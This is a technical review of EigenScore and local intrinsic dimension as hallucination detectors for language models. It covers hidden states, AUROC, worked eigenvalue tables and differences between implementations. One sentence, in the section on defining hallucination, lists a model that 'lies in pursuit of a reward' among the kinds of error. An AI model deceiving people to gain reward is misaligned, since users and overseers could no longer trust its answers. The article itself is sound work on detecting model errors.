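# EigenScore and local intrinsic dimension as signals of hallucination in language models

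## Wrong answers, hidden states and how a detector is scored

Language models give wrong answers in the same fluent prose as right ones. EigenScore and local intrinsic dimension (LID) are two scores meant to tell wrong answers from right ones using the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing its output. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced EigenScore. *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yin, Srinivasa and Chang, 2024) applied LID, an older idea from statistics, to the same problem.

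EigenScore measures how far the model's internal representations spread across several answers to the same question, generated with some randomness (ten answers in most of the original experiments). LID needs only one answer to the question, but it also needs a set of answers to other questions, and it measures how their representations lie around that of the answer being tested. For both scores, a higher number is supposed to mean that an error is more likely.

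### How a model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer ends. Because of the random draws, the same question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much they differ, and at a low temperature nearly all the draws land on the most probable tokens.

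Between the text and the probabilities lie the layers. Each token enters as a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta), and each layer adds something to that vector. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the step as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

where ℓ is the number of the layer. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward network processes each token's vector on its own. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. A text of twenty tokens in a model of thirty-two layers therefore leaves 640 hidden states behind, and a detector has to choose among them.

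EigenScore and LID both use the hidden state of the answer's last token, at a layer somewhere in the middle. The reason is that attention in these models only runs backwards. In the answer "the detroit red wings", the model computes the hidden state of "the" before "detroit" exists, so that state cannot depend on the team. Only the last token comes after everything else. (It comes after the question too. For EigenScore this hardly matters, since all the sampled answers follow the same question. For LID the neighbours follow different questions, so the distance between two hidden states may reflect the questions as much as the answers.)

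The last token's state has access to the whole answer but may not summarize it well, because the model uses that state to predict what comes next. The support for using it is empirical. Chen and colleagues compared different tokens and layers with LLaMA-7B on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. Using the last token gave better detection than averaging over all the answer's tokens, and layers near the middle did clearly better than the earliest and final ones.

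One reason to examine a model's hidden states is that they sometimes contain information that its answer does not express. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight models yes/no questions whose stated evidence ran against common sense, such as a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A simple classifier reading the hidden state of the last prompt token recovered the answer that the evidence supported at least 96.9% of the time in every model. The models' own answers matched the evidence between 35% and 52.5% of the time. This is encouraging for white-box detection in general, but the classifier was fitted to labelled examples, and neither EigenScore nor LID learns from labels. Hidden states could contain the right answer even if their spread or dimension does not reveal a wrong one.

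### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" now covers "a vast array of failures of faithfulness and factuality" (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*). Experiments on EigenScore and LID mostly use it much more narrowly, to mean an answer to a short question that a marking rule judges incorrect. A typical question, from the trivia set TriviaQA, is "Who directed The Cable Guy?", and a typical answer is a name. Such hallucinations are common. In tests by Yin and colleagues, Llama-2-7B answered 66% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but only 26% of those from HotpotQA, where a question often requires combining several facts.

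Because there are thousands of answers to mark, a program does it, usually with ROUGE-L. This metric finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and a reference answer share in the same order (gaps allowed) and converts its length into a score between 0 and 1. The main experiments in both original papers use a cut-off of 0.5 for a correct answer. The alternative is an LLM judge, a second language model that compares the two answers by meaning. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge to sort answers into correct, incorrect and refused. ROUGE-L, by contrast, gives "britain" and "the British Empire" a score of zero because they have no word in common. How much this weakness distorts the published results is disputed.

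Even with perfect marking, a single right-or-wrong label lumps together different kinds of error. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. Under identical instructions, it sometimes named the correct protein variant and sometimes a different one. They distinguish arbitrary errors like this from errors that the model repeats because it learned them from bad data, lies in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. A score that measures disagreement among answers may well detect arbitrary errors, but it is much less likely to detect an error that the model repeats every time.

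In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) also distinguish confident errors from admissions of ignorance. They audited papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 said their own work had done so.

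How hallucination is defined affects what a detector gets credit for. Kim and colleagues put each question to a model in many rewordings. They classified a question as expressed uncertainty when no version produced a correct answer and at least one produced something like "I don't know". That group made up 2% of the wrongly answered questions when the instructions asked only for an answer, and 32% when they added an instruction that allowed "I don't know". Seven detectors based on uncertainty gave this group their highest average score, 0.61 under the answer-only instructions, compared with 0.54 for confident errors that persisted across every rewording and 0.43 for errors that at least one rewording corrected. A detector can therefore earn a good part of its credit on questions where the model would have admitted ignorance if allowed to. *The Illusion of Progress* counts outright refusals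 as hallucinations, which has a similar effect.

"Confabulation" has two nearly opposite meanings in this literature. Farquhar and colleagues use it for errors that change from one sample to the next, while Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist however the question is phrased.

The right-or-wrong label also counts a lucky guess as correct, even when the model's guesses at the same question vary widely. Short questions with known answers leave out much of what people worry about in practice, including long reports with one false sentence and summaries that contradict their source.

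### Eigenvalues and determinants as the shape of a cloud

Each answer's hidden state is a vector, and its numbers can be read as the coordinates of a point. Several answers then form a cloud of points. In three dimensions, the cloud might be shaped like a baguette, long in one direction and thin in the other two, and lie at any angle.

A covariance matrix is a square table that records how much each coordinate varies across the cloud and how the coordinates vary together. From it we can calculate the cloud's own axes, which for a baguette-shaped cloud are its length, width and height, whichever way it points. We can also calculate the variance along each axis, which is the square of the typical spread. These variances are the matrix's eigenvalues. The determinant is their product, so it behaves like a squared volume.

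Suppose the typical spread along the three axes is 3, 1 and 1. The eigenvalues are then 9, 1 and 1, and their product, the determinant, is 9. If the spread along one of the thin axes shrinks to 0.1, that eigenvalue falls to 0.01 and the determinant to 0.09, a hundredth of its earlier value, although the cloud is as long as before. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the natural logarithm of the determinant falls from about 2.2 to about −2.4. If the cloud becomes completely flat in any direction, the determinant is zero and has no logarithm, so EigenScore adds a small constant to every eigenvalue.

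EigenScore is an average of such logarithms. Its matrix has a row and a column for each sampled answer, while the baguette's has them for each coordinate, but the eigenvalues measure spread in roughly the same way. When the answers nearly coincide, most of the eigenvalues are close to zero and the score is low.

LID instead measures the number of independent directions in which a cloud's points vary near one chosen point. A sheet of paper hanging in a room is two-dimensional everywhere, even though locating a point on it takes three coordinates. Making the sheet ten times larger increases the spread of its points, but its dimension is still two. A measure of volume and a measure of dimension can therefore give different results on the same data.

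### AUROC, counted by hand

EigenScore and local intrinsic dimension each give an answer a number, not a label of right or wrong. The standard measure of how well these numbers separate wrong answers from right ones is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If every wrong answer is paired with every right answer, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher score, with each tie counted as half.

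Chen and colleagues published worked cases for LLaMA-7B on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Five of them make a small example.

| Question | Model's answer | Mark | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which princes chose the Holy Roman Emperor? | electors | right | −2.63 |
| Who said "have you no sense of decency"? | Joseph Nye Welch | right | −1.85 |
| Who has won the most Stanley Cups? | the Detroit Red Wings | wrong | −2.63 |
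| Who said "I will not go quietly into the night"? | Douglas MacArthur | wrong | −1.61 |
| Where does the Highway of Heroes start and end? | Ottawa and Toronto | wrong | −1.05 |

Three wrong answers and two right ones make six pairs. The MacArthur and highway answers score higher than both right answers, which gives four pairs in the correct order. The Red Wings answer ties with "electors" and scores lower than Welch, which adds a half and nothing. The AUROC is 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75. (The tie is no accident: in both cases the model gave the same answer every time, so there was no spread to measure.)

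A detector that assigned scores at random would get about 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1. Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.790 for their method over thirty combinations of model and task, and 0.691 for a simpler entropy measure. Competing detectors often differ by a few hundredths.

Researchers can compare detectors by AUROC without choosing a cut-off, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Using a detector to flag answers does require a cut-off. Chen and colleagues set it at −1.74 for these cases, the value that best balanced errors caught against false alarms. On the five answers above, this cut-off flags two of the three wrong ones and neither of the right ones. Finding that value required answers already marked right or wrong, so a detector may need labels to set its cut-off even if it needs none to compute its scores. AUROC also doesn't depend on how common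 errors are, so when wrong answers are rare, a detector with a respectable AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms.

### The other detectors

Many hallucination detectors existed before EigenScore and LID, and most comparisons include the same few. Perplexity takes the least computation. Chen and colleagues compute it as the average negative log-probability of the tokens in a single answer, so it is high when the model gave its own words low probabilities. Length-normalised entropy is the average of that quantity over several sampled answers. Lexical similarity is the average ROUGE-L overlap between every pair of sampled answers, and a low value suggests hallucination.

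All three are sensitive to wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" give the same answer, but a method that works on words or token probabilities will register the differences in phrasing. Semantic entropy, developed by Farquhar and colleagues, deals with this by grouping sampled answers that imply each other and measuring how evenly the probability is spread over the groups. SelfCheckGPT checks one answer for consistency against other answers sampled for the same question, usually using a separate model.

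A trained probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled hidden states to predict whether an answer is right. One frequent baseline is a probe called SAPLMA, which Yin and colleagues trained on 3,000 labelled answers for each dataset. Probes can in principle detect any kind of error that leaves a trace in the hidden states, including errors the model repeats. But they depend on their training data, and Farquhar and colleagues found that their own probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions.

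These methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) uses a common division into black-box methods, which use only the text, gray-box methods, which also use token probabilities, and white-box methods, which use hidden states or attention. SelfCheckGPT is black-box. Probes, EigenScore and LID are white-box, so users who can reach a model only through a company's interface generally cannot compute them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for EigenScore.

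A white-box detector can achieve a high AUROC from hidden states even when the same information is available more easily in the model's output. Li and colleagues combined the information available outside the model (the prompt, the text of the answer, token probabilities and agreement among samples) into one predictor, then added a probe on the hidden states. They tested two models, of seven and eight billion parameters, on questions about cybersecurity. Adding the hidden states raised AUROC by 0.0016 for one model and 0.0040 for the other on a task of recalling catalogue identifiers, and by 0.0289 and 0.0596 on multiple-choice questions. The first task left little room for improvement, since the identifier alone already gave an AUROC of 0.98 for one of the models. The test used trained classifiers, so its figures do not carry over to EigenScore or LID, but the general concern applies to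 both.

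## How EigenScore is computed from repeated answers

Chen and colleagues presented EigenScore at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. (An unrelated method for detecting unusual inputs to diffusion models, which Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, introduced a year later, has the same name.)

### From ten answers to one number

The model first answers the question K times, usually ten, at a temperature of 0.5. This is equivalent to squaring the probabilities of the candidate tokens and rescaling them to add up to 1. If there are only two candidates, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the model picks the first about 94% of the time instead of 80%. Two more settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k = 5 limits each choice to the five most probable tokens, and top-p = 0.99 limits it to the most probable tokens that together hold 99% of the probability.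 With these settings, a stray improbable word is unlikely to cause much of the disagreement among the answers.

For each answer, the program keeps the hidden state of the last token at the middle layer. Chen and colleagues define this layer as half the number of layers, rounded down, which is 16 for the 32-layer LLaMA-7B. (One of their figures calls it layer 17, perhaps because it counts the input vectors as a layer.) The ten vectors become the columns of a matrix Z, with d rows and K columns, where d is 4,096 for LLaMA-7B. The next step is

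Σ = Zᵀ J_d Z, where J_d = I_d − (1/d) **1** **1**ᵀ

Here I_d is the identity matrix and **1** is a column of d ones. Multiplying a vector by J_d centers it by subtracting the average of its coordinates from each one. Each entry of the 10 × 10 matrix Σ is the dot product of two answers' centered vectors, which measures how closely they match. The diagonal entries are the centered vectors' squared lengths.

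J_d centers each answer's vector separately, by subtracting the mean of that vector's own entries. Measures of spread usually subtract the average of the ten vectors instead, which leaves only the differences between them. Because J_d doesn't do this, whatever the ten answers have in common stays in Σ and shows up as one large eigenvalue, even when all ten answers are identical.

For example, suppose two answers both have the vector (2, 0, 1). Subtracting the average coordinate, 1, turns each vector into (1, −1, 0). All four entries of Σ are then 2, and its eigenvalues are 4 and 0. If the second answer's vector is instead (2, 1, 0), it becomes (1, 0, −1). The diagonal entries of Σ are still 2, but the other two fall to 1, and the eigenvalues are 3 and 1. The eigenvalues add up to 4 in both cases, but when the answers differ, some of that total moves from the first eigenvalue to the second.

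The score is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues, after the addition of a small floor constant α = 0.001:

EigenScore = (1/K) log det(Σ + α I_K) = (1/K) (log λ₁ + log λ₂ + … + log λ_K)

Adding α to the diagonal of Σ adds α to each eigenvalue. The zero eigenvalue in the toy case becomes 0.001, so its logarithm is defined. With base-10 logarithms, the two identical answers score −1.20 and the two different ones score 0.24.

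EigenScore is computed for a question, not for an individual answer. In the published cases, the answer marked right or wrong appears to come from a separate run, because it is sometimes missing from the ten samples. When asked for the second book in the Alchemyst series, LLaMA-7B gave the title of the first, but two of its ten sampled answers were "the magician", which is correct. A user who received "the magician" would have seen the same EigenScore as one who received the wrong title.

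### Two published cases

The appendix to the original paper lists the ten eigenvalues for several Natural Questions items, so readers can check the arithmetic. For the question "where is fe best absorbed in the body" (Fe is iron), the ten sampled answers were "in the liver" twice, "small intestine" twice, "the small intestine" twice, and one each of "in the intestines", "in the small intestine", "fat" and "fatty tissues". For the Stanley Cup question, the model answered "the detroit red wings" every time.

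| | Iron: eigenvalue | log₁₀ | Stanley Cup: eigenvalue | log₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.716 | 0.570 | 5.235 | 0.719 |
| 2 | 0.434 | −0.362 | 0.001 | −3 |
| 3 | 0.378 | −0.423 | 0.001 | −3 |
| 4 | 0.175 | −0.756 | 0.001 | −3 |
| 5 | 0.099 | −1.003 | 0.001 | −3 |
| 6 | 0.042 | −1.376 | 0.001 | −3 |
| 7 | 0.025 | −1.603 | 0.001 | −3 |
| 8 | 0.001 | −3 | 0.001 | −3 |
| 9 | 0.001 | −3 | 0.001 | −3 |
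| 10 | 0.001 | −3 | 0.001 | −3 |
| Sum of logs | | −13.95 | | −26.28 |
| EigenScore | | −1.40 | | −2.63 |

Both results match the published scores, but only with base-10 logarithms. The paper's formula uses "log" without giving a base. In this field that usually means the natural logarithm, which would give −3.21 and −6.05.

Each repeated answer leaves one more eigenvalue at the floor of 0.001, because the same question followed by the same words gives the same hidden state and adds nothing new to the matrix. The iron question drew seven different strings and has seven eigenvalues above the floor. The two counts also match in nearly all the other Natural Questions cases in the appendix. For example, three strings ("britain", "england", "great britain") go with three eigenvalues above the floor, and nine versions of the Highway of Heroes route go with nine. The exception is a question about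 wine-producing states, where ten printed copies of "California," go with two eigenvalues above the floor, and five different strings go with nine in a second run with feature clipping. The trailing comma suggests that the appendix cuts some of these answers short. Each eigenvalue at the floor contributes −3 to the sum, or −0.3 to the score, so a large part of the difference between −1.40 and −2.63 comes from the iron question having three eigenvalues at the floor and the Stanley Cup question having nine.

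The published threshold of −1.74 maximises the geometric mean of the share of wrong answers that the detector flags and the share of right answers that it does not flag. The iron question scores above the threshold, and the paper counts this as a hallucination correctly caught. That label is harsh, because the model's graded answer was "in the small intestine" and the reference answer was "in the duodenum", which is the first part of the small intestine. The Stanley Cup answer is wrong but scores well below the threshold, so EigenScore misses it. Any other measure of disagreement among the samples would miss it too.

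### The results in 2024

Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on three open models from Meta, LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B, with four sets of questions. CoQA (7,983 questions) and SQuAD (5,928) supply a passage that contains the answer. Natural Questions (3,610) and TriviaQA (9,960) require the model to answer from memory. The table gives AUROC for LLaMA-7B. An answer counts as correct if its embedding and the reference answer's, both from a separate sentence-comparison model, have a cosine similarity above 0.9.

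| Question set | Perplexity | Length-normalised entropy | Lexical similarity | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.641 | 0.687 | 0.748 | **0.804** |
| SQuAD | 0.575 | 0.701 | 0.749 | **0.815** |
| Natural Questions | 0.740 | 0.728 | 0.738 | **0.765** |
| TriviaQA | **0.836** | 0.834 | 0.826 | 0.827 |

The other two models show the same pattern. On SQuAD, EigenScore reached 0.838 with LLaMA-13B and 0.817 with OPT-6.7B, compared with 0.774 and 0.728 for lexical similarity. On TriviaQA, perplexity scored higher than EigenScore with all three models. The results on Natural Questions lie in between. With OPT-6.7B, EigenScore led perplexity by 0.015, but by only 0.002 when ROUGE-L was used to mark the answers.

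The authors attribute the TriviaQA result to the short answers in that set. Most are only one or two words long, so averaging token probabilities loses little, and all the methods score about the same. This is plausible, but the question sets also differ in whether they give the model the relevant passage. EigenScore has its largest advantage on the two sets that do, where an error is usually a misreading. It has little or no advantage on the two that test memory, where errors are closer to what most people mean by hallucination. Because the sets with passages also have longer answers, the results on these four sets can't show whether answer length or the type of error explains the difference.

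The main comparison also slightly overstates EigenScore's advantage, because its scores in the table include feature clipping and the other methods' scores do not. Feature clipping is an additional step that limits extreme activations while the model generates. Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore and lexical similarity with and without clipping, using LLaMA-7B on CoQA. EigenScore scored 0.793 and lexical similarity 0.748 without clipping, and they scored 0.804 and 0.766 with it. The gap is therefore about 0.04 when both methods are treated the same way, smaller than the 0.056 in the table but still a real advantage by the standards of this literature.

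The comparison with semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT is weaker evidence. It covers only CoQA, with ten samples for OPT-6.7B and five for the LLaMA models. Here are the figures by sentence similarity, with the ROUGE-L figures in brackets:

| Model | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.631 (0.717) | 0.702 (0.741) | 0.719 (0.775) |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.649 (0.682) | 0.687 (0.729) | 0.712 (0.757) |
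| LLaMA-13B | 0.653 (0.667) | 0.681 (0.770) | 0.728 (0.798) |

EigenScore comes first in every row. However, Chen and colleagues copied the semantic entropy figures from an earlier paper by Duan and colleagues, *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (2023), instead of running the method themselves, and matched their number of samples to that paper's. Duan and colleagues' own method gives more weight to samples that agree in meaning with the others. For LLaMA-7B, it comes within 0.01 of EigenScore when answers are marked by sentence similarity (0.704 against 0.712), but falls well behind when they are marked by ROUGE-L (0.658 against 0.757).

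EigenScore's result for OPT-6.7B under sentence similarity is 0.719 here but 0.765 in the main experiments, although its ROUGE-L result is 0.775 in both. Both use ten samples, so the most likely explanation is that the similarity marking changed. The comparison with SelfCheckGPT, which Chen and colleagues ran themselves, is still fair. The rows are less informative about semantic entropy, and the gap of 0.06 to 0.09 is not a settled result.

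In a smaller experiment with Llama-2-7B and Falcon-7B, an open model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, EigenScore again beat the other methods on CoQA and Natural Questions, by 0.016 to 0.042 under sentence similarity. A second small experiment used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and measured accuracy at the best threshold instead of AUROC. EigenScore reached 76.7% when the prompt included five example questions and 81.3% when it included fifty. A method that trains 1,024 small classifiers on labelled TruthfulQA answers had a reported accuracy of 83.3%. EigenScore came within two points of that without any training, which is a respectable result, though fifty examples from the same question set help the model considerably.

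### How much the settings matter

Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore with 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 samples, using LLaMA-7B on Natural Questions. Detection improved up to about 15 samples and then levelled off. EigenScore outperformed lexical similarity and length-normalised entropy at every setting. They recommend 20 samples as the best compromise between accuracy and computation, but they used 10 in the main experiments, so the main results may slightly understate the method's performance.

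EigenScore and lexical similarity both got much worse at detecting hallucinations at temperatures above 1, while changing top-k made little difference. The authors recommend a temperature between 0.1 and 1.0. This makes sense because a high temperature flattens the probabilities, so the samples start to differ even on questions where the model strongly prefers one answer. At a temperature near zero, the model gives ten copies of the same answer to almost every question, so almost every score is near the minimum.

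The evidence for using the last token instead of an average of all tokens is weaker than the evidence for using the middle layers. The last token did better in the comparison, but it was taken from the middle layer, while the average was taken from the final layer. At least part of the difference is probably due to the layer, and an average over tokens at the middle layer might do nearly as well.

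### What it costs

Generating the answers takes nearly all the computing time. On an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, clipping and scoring together added 0.06 seconds per question. Scoring is quick because Σ has one row per answer instead of one per coordinate, and finding the eigenvalues of a 10 × 10 matrix takes far less computation than finding those of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

Generating ten answers takes less than ten times as long as generating one, because the hardware can produce them in parallel. Lexical similarity and length-normalised entropy need the same ten answers and take about as long as EigenScore. SelfCheckGPT took roughly ten times as long in the authors' test, because it runs a second language model over the samples. Perplexity is faster because it needs only the answer the user would get anyway. The extra computation for EigenScore is worthwhile on CoQA,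 where it beats perplexity by 0.16, but it brought no improvement on TriviaQA.

### Why scores from different programs do not match

Later researchers mostly run EigenScore from their own code or a shared library, and differences between these versions change the scores. LM-Polygraph, an open-source library of uncertainty measures for language models, has one widely available version. Its *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.sample* draws ten answers by default and takes the last token's state at half the model's depth, as in the original. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.eigenscore* then builds the matrix exactly as in the paper's formula, adds 0.001 to the diagonal and averages the logarithms. It uses natural logarithms and does no clipping.

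Switching from base 10 to natural logarithms multiplies every score by 2.303. This leaves the order of the questions and the AUROC unchanged, but a threshold must be multiplied by the same factor. In natural logarithms, the iron question scores −3.21, and even the Highway of Heroes question, with nine different answers and a published score of −1.05, scores about −2.42. Both are below the published threshold of −1.74. Using that threshold with natural logarithms would flag none of the published cases.

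The scale of the matrix matters more, because α stays at 0.001 however large the other numbers are. The paper's formula does not divide Σ by anything, but the published eigenvalues suggest that the code behind them did. With ten identical answers, the largest eigenvalue is ten times the squared length of one centred vector, so 5.23 in the Stanley Cup case implies a squared length of 0.52. The typical coordinate would then be about 0.011 across 4,096 coordinates, which is implausibly small for a hidden state halfway through LLaMA-7B. If 0.52 is instead the average squared coordinate, the typical coordinate is about 0.72. The code therefore almost certainly divided by the number of coordinates, as standard covariance routines do. LM-Polygraph does not divide, so its matrix would be about 4,096 times larger for the same answers.

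The published eigenvalues are enough to calculate how this changes the scores. The last column below gives the average natural logarithm of the eigenvalues after subtracting α from each, multiplying by 4,096 and adding α back.

| Question | Published score | Natural logarithm | Natural logarithm, matrix 4,096 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has won the most Stanley Cups? | −2.63 | −6.05 | −5.22 |
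| How many seasons of *Rules of Engagement* are there? | −1.60 | −3.69 | 2.09 |
| What is the second book in the Alchemyst series? | −1.41 | −3.26 | 1.73 |
| Where is iron best absorbed? | −1.40 | −3.21 | 2.60 |

The second and third questions swap places in the last column. The television question has seven eigenvalues above the floor, but two of them are tiny (0.011 and 0.004), so in the original they add little more than the floor would. The book question has only six, all of a decent size. Once the matrix is 4,096 times larger, even the smallest of the seven is more than ten thousand times the floor, and having one more eigenvalue affects the score more than the eigenvalues' sizes do. The model answered both questions wrong, so this swap would not change AUROC, though a swap between a right answer and a wrong one would.

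With the larger matrix, the score comes closer to counting how many different strings the model produced, and trivial differences in wording get more weight. For the question of who said "I will not go quietly into the night", the ten answers included both "robert f. kennedy" and "robert f kennedy". The smallest eigenvalue above the floor was 0.005, probably because of the missing full stop. It raises the published score by about 0.07 compared with an eigenvalue at the floor. With natural logarithms and the larger matrix, it raises the score by about 0.97. Part of the rise from 0.07 to 0.97 comes from the change of units, but the full stop's share of the score difference between the Stanley Cup and iron questions still doubles, from about 6% to 12%.

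Other versions change the input as well. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of sixteen detectors, use base-10 logarithms and the same α, but they average the hidden states over the saved token positions and by default use the last saved layer. If the program has saved every layer, this is the model's final layer, and the input resembles the averaged final-layer embedding that did worse in the original comparison. A poor result for OpenHalDet's EigenScore therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the 2024 method would do poorly. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) still uses the final token at a middle layer but omits feature clipping, which improved results by about 0.01 in the original tests.

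Even with the same code, scores depend on the setup. If LLaMA-7B had named the Red Wings twenty times instead of ten, the published calculation would give −2.80 instead of −2.63, because nineteen of the twenty eigenvalues would be at the floor. With five samples it would give −2.32. The minimum score also varies between questions. Ten repetitions of "Edward Kenway" in answer to a video game question scored −2.67, which means the large eigenvalue was about 2, compared with 5.23 for the Red Wings answers. Scores also change with the size of a model's activations and the number of coordinates. A threshold is therefore usable only with the model, layer, sample count and code that produced it, and anyone who changes one of these needs a new set of marked answers to find a new threshold.

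## What EigenScore measures

Chen and colleagues justify EigenScore by arguing that the logarithm of a covariance matrix's determinant "represents the differential entropy in the sentence embedding space". If that holds here, EigenScore measures the model's uncertainty about what to answer, accounting for the distances between possible answers. But the eigenvalues they published support a more modest interpretation, that the score mostly depends on how many differently worded answers the model gave, with an adjustment for how far apart those answers lie.

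### The entropy argument

Shannon entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over separate outcomes. With natural logarithms, a fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Differential entropy is the counterpart for continuous quantities. It replaces the probabilities with a density f and the sum with an integral, −∫ f(x) log f(x) dx. For a bell curve with standard deviation s, it is log s + 1.42, so doubling the width adds 0.69. Unlike Shannon entropy, it can be negative, and it falls to minus infinity as the curve narrows to a point.

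For a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in d dimensions) with covariance matrix Σ, the formula is

H = ½ log det Σ + (d/2)(log 2π + 1) = ½ (log λ₁ + … + log λ_d) + constant

EigenScore is also an average of logarithms of eigenvalues. So if the embeddings of a model's answers followed a Gaussian distribution and the matrix were their covariance, ranking questions by EigenScore would give the same order as ranking them by entropy.

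The embeddings don't follow a Gaussian distribution. Each possible string of tokens has one fixed hidden state, so the possible answers are separate points, and their differential entropy is minus infinity for every question. The Gaussian can still serve as an approximation, but it is a poor one when the answers fall into two or three tight groups. Suppose half of the samples name one singer and half name another. The Shannon entropy is 0.69 however far apart the two answers' embeddings are, while the Gaussian formula gives a value that grows without limit as that distance increases.

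The covariance matrix also has no usable determinant. Ten points always fit into a flat space of at most nine dimensions, just as three points always fit into a plane. In LLaMA-7B, with 4,096 coordinates, at least 4,087 of the eigenvalues are therefore zero. *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning* (2025), which also uses covariance as a stand-in for entropy, meets the same difficulty and replaces ordinary differential entropy with a version for the r-dimensional subspace that the data occupy:

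H = (r/2)(log 2π + 1) + ½ (log λ₁ + … + log λ_r)

This is finite, but it would not help rank questions because r differs between questions. Comparing a cloud that varies in two directions with one that varies in six is like comparing a length with a volume, and the result depends on the units.

EigenScore uses a floor constant, α, to avoid this problem. Every direction in which the ten answers do not vary gets a variance of 0.001, so all questions have the same number of directions and their scores are comparable. But the scores depend on the value chosen for α. If it were 0.000001, each such direction would lower the score by 0.6 instead of 0.3. The paper's ablations do not cover α.

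(One possible objection to the entropy argument fails. The formula calls for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and EigenScore uses a 10 × 10 one. The two have the same non-zero eigenvalues if the centering is the same, and once α is added to both, their log-determinants differ by the same constant for every question.)

### What the centering leaves in

The entropy argument holds only if the matrix is centered on the average answer. J_d instead centers each vector on its own mean coordinate, which removes one direction out of 4,096 and leaves nearly everything the answers have in common. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) more accurately calls the result a Gram matrix, a table of dot products between vectors.

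Σ is a covariance matrix if the ten answers are treated as variables and the 4,096 coordinates as observations. Subtracting each answer's average over the coordinates is then correct. Under this reading, the determinant describes the entropy of the ten numbers found at a randomly chosen coordinate, and it is high when no answer's vector can be predicted from the others. This is a reasonable measure of how little the answers duplicate each other, but it is not the entropy of the distribution from which the model draws its answers.

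The choice of centering undermines the interpretation of EigenScore, but it seems to matter little for detection in practice. When asked who sang on "The Great Gig in the Sky" (Clare Torry), LLaMA-7B answered "freddie mercury" ten times, for a score of −2.63. In a second run, with feature clipping, it gave that answer nine times and "claire torry" once, for a score of −2.38. If the vectors for the two answers are about equally long and at an acute angle, subtracting the average answer would change these scores to −3.00 and about −2.74, making the gap 0.26 instead of 0.25.

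In theory, if five of ten answers had a vector a and the other five had −a, all ten vectors would lie on one line through the origin, and the answers would score as low as ten identical ones. Hidden states that follow the same question probably share too much for this to happen.

Some later work describes a different quantity under the same name. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, define EigenScore as the trace of a covariance matrix, which is the sum of its eigenvalues and not of their logarithms:

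trace = (1/N) Σ ‖uᵢ − ū‖²

Here uᵢ is the embedding of answer i and ū is the average of all N embeddings. This measure is centered, as the entropy argument requires, but it is not proportional to Gaussian entropy, although the paper states that it is. Nguyen and colleagues object that EigenScore saturates when answers form two opposing groups, because the trace for unit-length vectors cannot exceed 1. This objection applies to the trace but not to the original method, which uses the log-determinant. Two opposing groups give a trace of 1, while ten mutually perpendicular answers give only 0.9. The log-determinant scores the ten perpendicular answers far higher than the two opposing groups.

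### A soft count of different wordings

In all eleven detection cases in the appendix by Chen and colleagues, the number of different strings equals the number of eigenvalues above the floor. In the iron case, both are seven. This match was not inevitable, because repeated answers only set an upper limit on the number of such eigenvalues. The counts and sums below are calculated from the published lists and do not appear in the paper.

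| Question (shortened) | Different strings | Eigenvalues above the floor | Sum of eigenvalues | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Stanley Cups | 1 | 1 | 5.24 | −2.63 |
| Princes who chose the emperor | 1 | 1 | 4.89 | −2.63 |
| A good used in place of another | 2 | 2 | 5.30 | −2.40 |
| Whom the US won independence from | 3 | 3 | 4.80 | −2.23 |
| "Have you no sense of decency" | 5 | 5 | 4.70 | −1.85 |
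| Largest part of the motor cortex | 5 | 5 | 4.88 | −1.69 |
| "I will not go quietly" | 6 | 6 | 4.58 | −1.61 |
| End of Mass in Latin | 6 | 6 | 4.78 | −1.59 |
| Second Alchemyst book | 6 | 6 | 3.91 | −1.41 |
| Iron absorption | 7 | 7 | 4.87 | −1.40 |
| Highway of Heroes | 9 | 9 | 4.55 | −1.05 |

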